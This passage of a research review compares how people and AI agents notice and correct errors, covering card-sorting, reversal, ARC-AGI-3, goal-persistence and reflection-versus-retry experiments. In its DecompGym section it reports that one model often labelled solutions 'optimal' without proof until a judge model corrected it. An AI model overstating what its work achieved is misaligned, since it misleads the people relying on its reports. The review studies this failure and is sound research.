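Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave a card-sorting test to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and to 11 people. In their version, a player completes a rule by making five correct matches in a row, and the score for that rule is five divided by the number of guesses it took. People averaged 0.782 from memory and 0.838 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, as the models always could. A score of 0.782 means about 6.4 guesses per rule, which is close to the best a player can expect without luck.

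The top models matched or exceeded people at card sorting when the cards came as text. More models reached the human range on this test than on the study's other two, which covered abstract patterns and spatial memory. Weaker models had trouble with pictures of the cards, and made most of their errors after they had found the right rule. Some drifted away from it, and others went back to a rule that the feedback had excluded. Haznitrama and colleagues gave the models automatic notes that restated their current position and earlier moves. The notes seemed to help on the hardest picture version, but the improvement fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.052).

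Card sorting is an easy test of diagnosis because there are only three or four possible rules and the instructions usually warn that the rule will change. Li and colleagues, for example, told people and models that after an error message "it's time to adjust your rule". Players who follow that advice only have to work out which of the remaining rules applies.

### When nothing announces the change

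Reversal learning tests belief revision with only two options. One is rewarded until, without warning, the reward switches to the other. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human choices in psychology experiments. Over 32 runs, Centaur shifted only weakly, on average, away from the option that was no longer rewarded, and in some runs it did not shift at all.

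The same paper includes a much simpler model based on repeating choices. It predicts people's next choice reasonably well, but it does not behave like people when it plays the game itself. Presumably people repeat their last choice on most turns, so a model can predict them well and still miss the few turns when they change their minds, which are the ones that matter for learning from error.

*Reflection-Bench* (2024) used a two-option game in which the rewarded option switched in a regular two-step pattern. None of the models, all now old, recognised the pattern, and they kept making the same mistakes through all 20 blocks. Without human results on the same game, it is hard to say how bad this is.

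Ye tested the idea in a setting closer to real agent work. Each agent had three groups of scheduling tools that did the same job under different names. Only one group worked at any time, and calls to the other two returned only a failure message. Over 90 turns, the working group could change after turns 15, 40 and 65. Ye copied each run at the later two points and continued it in three ways: with no change, with a change back to a group that had worked before, and with a change to one that had never worked. The table gives the share of turns after turn 40 in which the agent completed its task.

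| Model | No change | Change to a group that had worked before | Change to a group that had never worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 did best, but it seldom settled on the working tools. It usually called several groups of tools in the same turn, so one of the calls was likely to succeed. Counting only completed tasks would make it seem to have adapted to the change, so Ye also measured the share of calls that went to the working group after each change and multiplied these shares together. GPT-5.5 scored 0.14 on this measure, where 1 is perfect.

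Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.86, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose from 0.38 to 0.74. Both models could follow a sensible policy but had not adopted it unprompted. Scores rose only slightly for MiMo-V2.5, from 0.13 to 0.15, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from 0.25 to 0.32.

Ye points out that calling every tool at once protects an agent against unreliable tools, though it requires more calls and adds delay. But it also lets the agent succeed without working out which tools have failed. Ye didn't test people, so we don't know whether they would have settled on the group of working tools sooner.

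### Thinking aloud in ARC-AGI-3

The closest comparison of how people and recent agents correct their beliefs comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, played on coloured grids. Players must work out what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels add new rules or combine old ones.

In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked paid participants to think aloud as they played, saying whatever went through their minds. An on-screen reminder appeared after about ten seconds of silence. The study covers 144 completed games by 64 people and 119 by agents that ran on Claude and GPT models from 2026 and have public records of their reasoning.

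Thinking aloud during play often records what a player believes before the outcome is known, which is an advantage over the forms in TEC, which people filled in after they knew that their answer was wrong. It can also explain an ambiguous action. A player who keeps pushing the same block may be running a test, carrying out a solution or clinging to a mistaken idea, and the movements would look the same.

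The method has limits too, because people don't say everything they think. Participants sometimes marked an insight with only an exclamation, and Liu and colleagues had to infer the insight from the next few moves. The participants also knew that the researchers cared more about detailed commentary than speed, which may have made them play more thoughtfully than usual.

Liu and colleagues recorded three kinds of error: plans that did not achieve their goal, beliefs that contradicted the rules of the game, and inputs that differed from what the player intended, such as a click just outside a button.

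| | People (144 games) | Agents (119 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed plans | 1,002 | 822 |
| Later recovered | 916 (91%) | 728 (89%) |
| Wrong beliefs about the rules | 15 | 593 |
| Later corrected | 11 (73%) | 451 (76%) |
| Unintended inputs | 136 | 7 |
| Later corrected | 134 (99%) | 6 (86%) |

Some human corrections are clearly diagnostic. One participant believed that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, but later found that clicking the shape's white endpoint was enough and explicitly took back the earlier explanation. Another planned to place an orange object and then move a yellow one. Moving the yellow object also shifted the orange one, so the participant worked out a new order of moves that accounted for the link.

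### Why the similar rates do not settle the matter

People and agents recovered from about nine in ten failed plans and corrected about three in four wrong beliefs. These rates can't establish whether they are equally good at learning from errors, because every game in the comparison ended in a win. A player must get past most obstacles to win, so a high recovery rate is almost guaranteed. The comparison leaves out players who gave up or ran out of time, who are the most likely to have repeated a failed idea until the end. The rates also don't account for how long a recovery took, so a player who fixed a plan on the next move counts the same as one who needed fifty more.

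The agents also had a lot of help from the three harnesses in the comparison. VISTA stores what the agent has seen so the agent can look it up later. Schema has the agent build a working model of the game in code. OPINE-World has the agent test hypotheses and check its model of the game against replays. Each harness does part of the work of noticing and correcting mistakes, so the results can't show what the models would do without one.

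The study also suggests that models do better when more of their reasoning is preserved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 12 of the 25 games with a standard harness, which let it carry notes forward, and all 25 with one that preserved more of its reasoning. It later abandoned 55 of the 221 rules it had correctly recognised with the standard harness, compared with 4 of 132 with the other. The second setup left less of a public record, so some lapses may have gone unnoticed, but the difference is large.

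The figures on wrong beliefs are even harder to compare. Agents expressed about five per game and people about one in every ten games, but people surely held more than they expressed. Agents write their assumptions in notes and code, where a reader can check each one against the rules, while people state few of theirs as definitely. With only 15 human cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share corrected runs from about 48% to 89%, so people could be much better or much worse than the agents at correcting their beliefs. Liu and colleagues checked samples of several other kinds of label by hand but report no such check for errors and corrections.

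### Exploring without a hypothesis

People and agents seemed to differ in how they gathered information. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the purpose of each stretch of play. One of them reviewed 30 cases and agreed with the model on all of them. The figures below cover actions that served at least partly to gather information.

| Purpose | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
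| Testing a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Investigating an unexpected outcome | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| More than one of these | 0.1% | 35.5% |

A game can call for both open exploration and more targeted investigation. In one case of open exploration, a participant said they didn't know what some new purple objects were, then clicked them and tried to jump a green object across them. In another game, a participant who had learned to teleport arrived in the wrong place. They reviewed their earlier actions, tried other patterns and suggested that the character's size might affect the destination. This targeted investigation is the category closest to diagnosing an error, and it made up a larger share of people's information-gathering than of the agents'.

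The gap in open exploration may be smaller than it looks. More than a third of the agents' actions fell into the mixed category, compared with almost none of the people's. If all of these included some open exploration, the agents' share would be 46.2%, slightly above the human figure. The gap could therefore be anywhere from zero to 30 percentage points.

Other counts are consistent with agents committing to a specific guess sooner than people do. When the goal of a level was unclear, agents named at least one possible goal on 79 of 83 occasions, and people on 36 of 57. People said 79 times that they did not understand a rule and offered no explanation, while agents did so 29 times. An agent that always has a hypothesis can test it efficiently, but it may take longer to find a cause that none of its hypotheses include. The data don't show whether this happened. Agents recognised a rule an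 average of 24.4 actions after first encountering its effect, compared with 90.8 for people. These averages cover only the rules that players showed they had recognised, and people may have understood some of them well before they said so.

### Persisting with a goal

Players can also repeat themselves by refusing to give up a goal. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, studied this with a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions, picked its ingredients in order, and learned whether the recipe was right. Players could try to learn all six recipes or stay with one. The researchers used earlier data from 175 people and ran each model 50 times, with every previous turn in its context.

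| Player | Chose the same potion again | Recipes correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 87% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 7% |
| Centaur | 35% | 26% |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated their choice of potion equally often, but for GPT-5 this was a reasonable way to collect successes because it had found a recipe that worked. A surprise test at the end showed that it had learned little about the other potions, though it had not been asked to learn about them.

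Claude's repetition was a failure to learn. In a typical run, it tried to brew the same potion on nearly every turn and never succeeded. A potion that takes two of the four ingredients has only 12 possible recipes, and one that takes all four has 24. Claude must therefore have repeated failed recipes more than 100 times, even though its context listed every failure. A player who tried each recipe once would have found the right one within 24 turns.

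This failure depended on the setting. When Molinaro and colleagues replaced potions and ingredients with acrobatic moves but kept the game's structure, Claude's success rate rose from 7% to 45%. Prompting models to reason step by step cut Qwen's repeated choices from 94% to 69% and Gemini's from 53% to 30%, but slightly increased GPT-5's. Claude was not tested with this prompt. GPT-5.4, which played the human version of the game through a web browser, tended to repeat both potions and recipes whether or not they had worked, and got 27% right.

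Many people worked through the possible recipes in the order the ingredients appeared on screen. They averaged about 13 such attempts each, and no model averaged as many as four. Working in order saves people from remembering every failed combination, so a model with a full record needs the method less. But the models did not adopt it even when Molinaro and colleagues shortened the record.

A second game measured when players abandon a goal that is no longer worth pursuing. Players filled fishing nets with one kind of animal at a time and lost their progress if they switched to another. The offers changed, so switching was sometimes the better choice. Molinaro and colleagues estimated how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. This score would be 0 for an ideal player and is positive for one who persists too long.

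People scored 3.17, so they held on to their goals well past the best moment to leave. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.49) and Qwen3 32B (2.67) did not differ significantly from them. GPT-5 persisted more (4.55), and Centaur gave up too early (−1.68). Claude switched once in each of 10 runs and never in the other 30, too seldom to be scored. Gemini may resemble people because the human data were public and could have been part of its training. Despite its similar score, Qwen filled fewer nets than people did (34 on average, compared with 39), partly because it more often chose a poor alternative when it switched.

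Models can also change course too readily. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), each member of a group submitted a number in every round, and the group used feedback to move towards a target. Models changed their numbers far more often than people did throughout the game. People in medium and large groups changed theirs less and less as the group approached the target, and some kept the same number for an entire game. The paper suggests that they may have settled into roles or kept their numbers unchanged to reduce noise, in which case repeating a choice was a sensible response to the feedback.

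## Experiments that compare reflection with simply trying again

Reflection has clearly outperformed retrying without memory of earlier attempts in some experiments, made no measurable difference in many, and worsened results in a few. The clearest gains with recent models came when the agent was told specifically what was wrong.

### The gains that Reflexion reported

Shinn and colleagues reported gains on three kinds of task in 2023, with a different control for each.

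On ALFWorld, a household text game, a GPT-3 agent that reflected before retrying completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts. A baseline agent that retried without reflecting stopped improving after its sixth or seventh attempt, and its final completion rate was about 22 percentage points lower.

HotPotQA is a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Reflection raised the score of a GPT-4 agent that could search Wikipedia from 39 correct answers out of 100 to 51. The baselines retried without reflection and never solved a question they had failed at first. This is odd because they ran at a temperature of 0.7, at which a model's output varies, so a few retries should have succeeded by luck.

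In the best-known programming result, the score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, rose from 80% to 91% with reflection. The 80% comes from GPT-4 writing each program once, so the comparison has no control for retrying without reflection. On a second set of Python problems, the score fell from 80% to 77%.

Two smaller tests come closer to isolating the effect of reflection. On HotPotQA, with the relevant passages supplied, an agent that reflected scored 8 points higher than one that only saw the record of its last attempt. On 50 hard programming problems in Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% in one try. It still solved 60% when it could retry with test results but without reflecting, and 68%, or four more problems, when it also reflected. Reflecting without tests lowered the score to 52%, because the agent couldn't tell which programs were already right and damaged some of them.

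### What the word "wrong" gives away

In the HotPotQA experiment, the software compared each answer with the correct one and showed the agent whether it had failed. This feedback alone can raise the agent's score, even if the agent doesn't diagnose its errors.

Suppose an agent guesses blindly on a question with four options. Its chance of being right is 1/4. If it then learns that its answer was wrong, and can see which answer it gave, three options remain and its chance on the next guess is 1/3. Its chance of success within two tries is

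1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3) = 1/2.

A guesser who forgets the first answer has a 1/4 chance again on the second try, so the chance of at least one correct answer in two tries is 7/16, or about 44%. In general, a guesser who never repeats a rejected option solves an *n*-option question within *k* tries with probability *k*/*n*. Being told "wrong" reveals the answer to a true-or-false question, but it barely helps on an open question with thousands of possible answers, because it rules out only one of them.

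The signal also protects correct answers, because the loop stops once the agent is right, before it can change its answer to a wrong one. This protection cancels out when reflection is compared with memory-free retry that stops in the same way, but not when reflection is compared with the first attempt alone.

Simhadri (2026), in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, ran a version of Reflexion on Gemini 2.5 Flash with up to seven attempts, stopping as soon as an answer was correct. On FEVER, a fact-checking test, accuracy rose from 62.2% to 78.4%. FEVER has only three labels (supported, refuted, and not enough information), so an agent that treated each new attempt as a sign that its last label was wrong would always be right by the third attempt. Simhadri's agent evidently did not do this consistently, since it still missed more than a fifth of the claims. But the experiment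 did not include a memory-free retry with the same stopping rule, so we can't tell how much of the 16-point gain came from reflecting. Simhadri warns that the reported accuracy is optimistic, because an agent in real use could not check its answers against the true ones to decide when to stop.

### Correction without outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested the effect of removing this signal. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer a question, review the answer for problems and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the researchers used the true answer to decide when to stop. In the other, the models judged for themselves whether to keep their answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics (GSM8K), everyday reasoning (CommonSenseQA) and HotPotQA.

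| Model and test | First answer | Up to two corrections, stopped by the true answer | Two corrections, no outside signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose when the correction loop used the true answer and fell when it didn't. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer on GSM8K, it was more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

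The gains in the middle column need not come from good corrections either. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so guessing at random among the options not yet rejected would fix half of GPT-3.5's wrong answers in two tries. That would raise its score to 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% it actually reached. The same guessing would have raised GPT-4's score to 91%, but GPT-4 reached only 85.5%, probably because it tended to keep its first answer.

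Huang and colleagues found two more ways a comparison can make self-correction look better than it is. One is to ignore how many responses each method uses. When three copies of a model debated their answers to GSM8K, they scored 83.0% after nine responses in total, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. The other is to give the model better instructions for correcting its answer than for writing the first one. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly say that it had to use all of them. When Huang and colleagues added that instruction, the first draft covered 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction reduced this to 75.1%.

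These models are old, but a more recent comparison with people found much the same. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had people and models answer 709 four-option mathematics questions, then review their answers without being told whether they were right. People's average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0%. The five main models' accuracy rose or fell by less than two percentage points, and their second answers were about as good as answers generated from scratch. DeepSeek-R1 started at 94.8% and had little room to improve, but GPT-4o fell from 80.1% to 78.7%. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern.

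People may have improved just by spending more time on each question, so the result doesn't prove that they diagnosed their errors. Tao and colleagues also told the models which answers were wrong. Some models then recovered more often than if their answers had been reshuffled at random, and others less often.

### Eight kinds of reflection on multiple-choice questions

Renze and Guven (2024), in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, tested which part of a reflection helps a model correct its answers. They gave nine models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from ten exams, then had them retry the ones they missed. Eight versions of the agent got different kinds of help. The simplest, called Retry, was told only that its answer was wrong. Six others also received keywords for the error, general advice, instructions, an explanation of the mistake, a worked solution, or all five together. The eighth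 received all five with the answer left in.

Every version improved on the first attempt for every model, and Renze and Guven report that all the improvements were statistically significant. Improvement was almost inevitable because the agents retried only the questions they had missed and kept their credit for the rest, so their scores could not fall. Comparing Retry with the versions that had more text is more informative. The table shows the recovery rates for two of the models, calculated from the published scores.

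| Help before the second attempt | GPT-4 (214 failures) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (249 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Retry: told only "incorrect" | 19% | 25% |
| Keywords | 21% | 22% |
| General advice | 25% | 29% |
| Instructions | 29% | 21% |
| Explanation | 42% | 24% |
| Worked solution | 65% | 27% |
| All of these | 68% | 26% |
| All of these, answer not removed | 86% | 89% |

For GPT-4, more detailed help led to far more recoveries. But the model could see the correct answer when it wrote its reflections. Renze and Guven then deleted the answer's letter and wording from the text. A worked solution still points to the answer, and they acknowledge that explanations, instructions and solutions leak information in this way. GPT-4's 65% therefore shows how well it can follow a solution after the stated answer has been removed.

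General advice, which is less likely to reveal the answer, added little. For eight of the nine models, the overall score with advice was between 1.2 points lower and 3.3 points higher than with Retry. The exception was Llama 2 70B, which gained 11 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained almost nothing from any kind of text that didn't include the answer.

Retry also isn't a memory-free control, because the agent knew it had failed. Renze and Guven set the temperature to 0, so a memory-free retry would have produced nearly the same answers. They suggest that a model told of its failure may work more carefully or choose its second-best answer. On retry, GPT-4 recovered a smaller share of questions than blind guessing among the remaining options would have (33% with four options, 25% with five). The sample prompt for the second attempt doesn't include the earlier answer, so the model couldn't rule it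 out.

### Equal attempts after the same first failure

In September 2026, Bai and colleagues published the most careful comparison so far with memory-free retry, *VRL-Bench*. Every method starts from the same recorded first attempt. If that attempt failed, each method gets up to five more, with the same limit on actions, and stops at the first success. Apart from the memory-free agent, each agent carries text forward in one of three ways:

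- Reflexion adds a new reflection to the list after each failure.
- DC-Cu rewrites a single "cheatsheet" after each failure.
- ACE adds entries to a "playbook" and never removes any.

The last two are adapted from methods designed to carry lessons from one task to another, but here they could use only failures from the current case.

Bai and colleagues used three small, inexpensive models in two environments. MiniWoB consists of short exercises on web pages, such as logging in or booking a flight, and each new attempt uses a new version of the same exercise. In WebShop, the agent must find and buy a product that matches a request, which stays the same across attempts. The table shows the percentage of cases solved within six attempts.

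| Environment and model | Retry | Reflexion | DC-Cu | ACE | Reflexion minus retry (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 85.8 | 89.4 | +1.6 (−0.6 to +4.1) |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 81.6 | 84.5 | +3.4 (−0.3 to +8.1) |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 82.7 | −1.3 (−3.3 to +0.8) |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0 | 51.0 | 46.0 | 59.0 | +6.0 (0.0 to +12.0) |
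| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 | +16.0 (+8.0 to +25.0) |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0 | 46.0 | 39.0 | 45.0 | −4.0 (−12.0 to +4.0) |

Reflexion beat retry in four of the six settings, but only its 16-point gain on WebShop is clearly more than chance. Both losses were with GLM-4.7-FlashX and are small enough to be noise. ACE beat retry in five settings, with three clear gains. DC-Cu did worse than retry in four, and its 11-point loss with GLM-4.7-FlashX on WebShop is also clear (the interval runs from −19 to −3). Written memory can therefore make an agent do worse than retrying without it. However, each method had only one run per setting, and the intervals don't account for variation between runs.

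Reflexion's gain on WebShop was large even when counted in individual requests. GPT-5.4 nano failed 72 of the 100 requests at first. It recovered 11 of them by retrying and 27 with Reflexion. Reflexion also used about 78,500 tokens (the units of text that models process) per request, compared with 21,700 for retrying without memory. With the same number of tokens, the memory-free agent could have made about 15 attempts per request on average, instead of about four. Bai and colleagues matched the number of attempts but not the number of tokens, so additional retries might have closed some of the gap.

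This design measures the net value of reflection, which is the number of tasks solved only with reflection minus the number solved only by retrying. On WebShop with GPT-5.4 nano, Reflexion solved 19 requests that retrying did not, and failed three that retrying solved. With GLM-4.7-FlashX, Reflexion solved six that retrying did not, and failed ten that retrying solved.

The design can't show whether any diagnosis was right. A reflection that names the product the agent bought also rules that product out, just as "wrong" rules out one of four options. The record of a failed purchase also includes a score, such as 0.67, from which the agent can tell that it was partly right. The memory-free agent has neither piece of information, and either could improve results even if the agent with memory misunderstood why the purchase failed. *LEAF*, whose tasks have a known cause, also compares agents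 that keep their history with agents that start fresh.

### Showing the reflections only some of the time

An agent that writes a useful reflection may still do better if it sometimes ignores it. Bai and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on the two tasks from the original Reflexion experiments. The agent wrote a reflection after every failure, but before each new attempt, the harness showed it the stored text with a probability of 75%, 50% or 25%. Bai and colleagues compared these schedules with always showing the text and with retrying without memory. The table gives the percentage solved by the end of each attempt for those two extremes.

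| Task and schedule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, always shown | 36.0 | 43.0 | 46.0 | 48.0 | 49.0 | – |
| HotPotQA, never shown | 36.0 | 42.0 | 44.0 | 47.0 | 50.0 | – |
| ALFWorld, always shown | 56.7 | 68.7 | 76.1 | 76.1 | 76.1 | 76.1 |
| ALFWorld, never shown | 56.7 | 64.2 | 67.2 | 70.9 | 71.6 | 74.6 |

Reflection helped on ALFWorld only in the early attempts. After the third attempt, the agent that always saw its reflections solved no more tasks, while the agent without memory kept solving them and nearly caught up. Reflection's lead shrank from nine points after three attempts to 1.5 after six, so its measured benefit depends on when the experiment ends.

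The HotPotQA results also cast doubt on the baselines used by Shinn and colleagues, which recovered no failed questions. The memory-free agent recovered 14 of its 64. The models and setups differ, but if retries normally recover some questions, a baseline that recovers none overstates the benefit of reflection.

Showing the reflections three quarters of the time gave the highest final score on ALFWorld (81.3%) but the lowest on HotPotQA (45%). The ALFWorld score is 6.7 points above memory-free retry, but the interval runs from −2.2 to +15.7. The evidence is a little stronger for success averaged over all six attempts, where the gain was 7.1 points (0.9 to 13.3).

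Different schedules also recovered different cases. On ALFWorld, the best single schedule recovered 33 of the 58 initial failures, and the five together recovered 49. Bai and colleagues see this as evidence of a trade-off between using lessons from a failure and exploring something else. Some of the difference must be luck, though, because five runs of the same schedule would also recover different cases. They did not run one schedule five times to compare.

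The reflections did make the agent vary its behaviour more. On ALFWorld, it exactly repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions in an estimated 10.9% of attempts when it could see the reflections, compared with 37.6% when it could not. No exact repeat succeeded, and only about a fifth of the changed sequences did.

### How one account can use up every attempt

An agent uses its reflection to decide where to look next, so if the reflection is wrong, the agent may keep looking in the wrong place until its attempts run out. In one WebShop case, GPT-5.4 nano bought a kosher sea salt that didn't meet the request. With Reflexion, it reopened the same product and bought it again on all five remaining attempts. An agent without memory might have made the same mistake, but nothing in its context would have led it back to that salt.

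VEX², a method that Bai and colleagues propose, tries to prevent this by making the model plan all its remaining attempts together. After each failure, the model receives the task, the full record of failed attempts and the number of attempts left. It then writes a plan with four parts:

1. It lists what the record supports, and treats an action as successful only if the environment's response confirms it.
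2. It sets out several different approaches to the whole task.
3. It divides the remaining attempts among these approaches. It marks one for the next attempt, holds others in reserve, and gives no attempts to those it has set aside.
4. It writes guidance for the next attempt.

If that attempt also fails, the model makes a new plan with one fewer attempt. In the sea salt case, it assigned three of the five attempts to a different product, one to checking the original product's options and one to a new search. It assigned none to buying the same item again, and it succeeded on the fourth attempt overall.

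VEX² solved more cases than retry in all six settings, by 1.6 to 6.6 points on MiniWoB and by 8 to 17 points on WebShop, though both gains with GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due to chance. With GPT-5.4 nano, VEX² beat Reflexion by about one point in each environment, which could also be due to chance. The sea salt case exaggerates the contrast, because Bai and colleagues' selection rule allowed only cases in which Reflexion repeated one product and failed.

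The experiment doesn't show why VEX² worked. VEX² instructed the model to consider alternatives, but also gave it the number of attempts left, the raw record of its failures and three worked examples, and any of these may have helped. No one checked whether the model's explanations for the failures were correct. An agent that spreads its attempts over several explanations can succeed when only one is right, even if it can't tell which.

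### Small models, equal costs and specific feedback

For small models, a comparison with simply trying again can reverse the conclusion that feedback helps. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave code models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters up to eight retries on 378 Python problems. The smallest model solved 56.6% on its first try. When it saw its failed program and the test results, it reached 68.8%, an apparent gain of 12.2 points. But it reached 74.9% when it received only the original problem again. Asking it to diagnose the failure before rewriting the program made no difference to the 68.8% result.

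Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, meaning that models that saw their failed program often produced a nearly identical one. Reflection weakened this tendency but did not remove it. At 7 billion parameters, reflection scored 82.8% and blind retry scored 82.0%. This difference is well within chance, and reflection used 2.5 times as many tokens.

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, matched the number of tokens each method generated and never told the models whether they were right. The tests covered mathematics problems and general-purpose models of the same sizes. None of the seven methods was reliably better in any setting than a majority vote over independent answers. In its published form, Reflexion never retried on the smallest model, because the model judged all its answers correct. When Mirzaei forced the model to reflect and try again, Reflexion did worse than the majority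 vote, and it still did worse at 7 billion parameters.

Results with stronger models look better for reflection, at least when the feedback is specific. *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The models had to write programs that solve large optimisation problems by splitting them into parts in a prescribed way. As in *VRL-Bench*, both conditions shared a first attempt. In one condition, the model then started again from the original task. In the other, the same model diagnosed the failure and revised its program.

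Across the 12 models, 119 of 972 first attempts failed. A single retry fixed 94 of these failures with reflection and 67 with a fresh start. After ten attempts, the totals were 117 and 110, so reflection mostly reduced the number of attempts needed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved every task on their first attempt, so these tasks could not be used to measure how much reflection helps the strongest models.

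Much of the gain came from correcting one type of mistake by one model. Claude Sonnet 5 often labelled a solution "optimal" when its program had not proved that no better one existed. A separate judge model read the code and explained the problem. On one task, Claude made the same claim in all ten attempts without memory, but corrected it on the next attempt after receiving the judge's explanation. If Cheng and colleagues had accepted such claims, the advantage of reflection after one retry would have shrunk from 27 cases to eight. The agent only had to act on the judge's diagnosis. It also kept its old program, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the reflection, the program or the judge's comments.

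When the judge had rejected a program's method, the next attempt with reflection met every requirement in 41 of 44 cases. When the program's answer wasn't good enough, the agent learned only that the result had to improve, and the next attempt succeeded in 25 of 64 cases. Most of GPT-6 Luna's failures were of this second kind. Within three attempts, it solved 75 of the 81 tasks with reflection and 76 without.

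## Checking whether the same error comes back

In *DecompGym*, Claude Sonnet 5 dropped an unproven claim after a judge model explained the problem. Recovery rates don't show whether a particular fault has gone away. Researchers can check this by counting how many of the failed retries failed in the same way as before. This same-error repetition is often high, but some of it would occur even if the two failures were unrelated.

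### How often unrelated failures match

Suppose a researcher sorts an agent's failures into three categories, and 80% fall into the first, 15% into the second and 5% into the third. Two failures picked at random will belong to the same category with probability

0.8² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.665.

Unrelated failures therefore match about 66.5% of the time, so an agent that repeated its error in 70% of failed retries would be barely above chance. With ten equally common categories, chance would be only 10%, and the same 70% would be a striking result. Broad categories make repetition look worse than narrow ones do, because more unrelated failures match by chance.

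Dividing the excess by the room above chance gives a fairer figure:

(observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

For a 70% repetition rate, this is 0.10 with the three uneven categories and 0.67 with the ten even ones.

A baseline of this kind shows whether retries tend to fail in the same way as earlier attempts, but not whether reflection made any difference, because agents that start afresh also repeat errors. *ReFlect* (2026) reports three separate runs of two older models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, on 300 problems. When the models reasoned step by step without a retry loop, about 21% of the problems they got wrong had the same wrong answer in all three runs. With Reflexion, the figures were 9% and 11%.

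To measure how reflection affects repetition, researchers also need the repetition rate of an agent that retries without reflection. Bai and colleagues included this baseline in *VRL-Bench*, where GPT-4o-mini exactly repeated a failed sequence of actions far less often when it could see its reflections than when it could not.

### Eight models writing trick questions

Weatherhead and colleagues tested whether models repeat an error they have just explained. The models had to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

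A valid new question needed a tempting wrong answer, a single right answer, clear wording and simple mathematics, and could not copy a question in the test. The models invented questions in half of the sessions and supplied trick questions from elsewhere in the other half.

The test covered eight models from 2025 or earlier, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model wrote four questions in each of eight sessions. When a question failed, the model explained why and wrote itself advice in three forms: keywords, an explanation and step-by-step instructions. It then tried four times to replace the question, once with each form of advice and once with none. This procedure is adapted from Renze and Guven.

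Only 59 of the 256 original questions were valid, which left 197 to replace. The table shows what happened to the replacements. The numbers of valid replacements and different failures are inferred from the published totals.

| Advice before the retry | Valid | Failed in the same way | Failed in a different way |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 127 | 16 |
| Keywords | 51 | 122 | 24 |
| Instructions | 47 | 127 | 23 |
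| Explanation | 69 | 108 | 20 |

Of the 567 replacements that failed, 484 (85.4%) failed in the same category as before. To estimate chance, Weatherhead and colleagues shuffled the category labels of the failed replacements 10,000 times within each combination of task and advice. The shuffled labels matched 74.7% of the time, so the models repeated an error category in about 60 more cases than expected by chance. On the scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (constant repetition), this is 0.42.

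Retrying without advice worked about as well as retrying with keywords or instructions. Explanations helped more on average, but the advantage was not statistically significant in six of the eight models. The repetition rate barely reflects this difference because it excludes successful retries. Among failed retries, repetition was 88.8% without advice and 84.4% with an explanation. Among all retries, it was 64% and 55%. The rate among all retries is more useful because an error fixed by reflection should count in reflection's favour.

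#### What the excess repetition means

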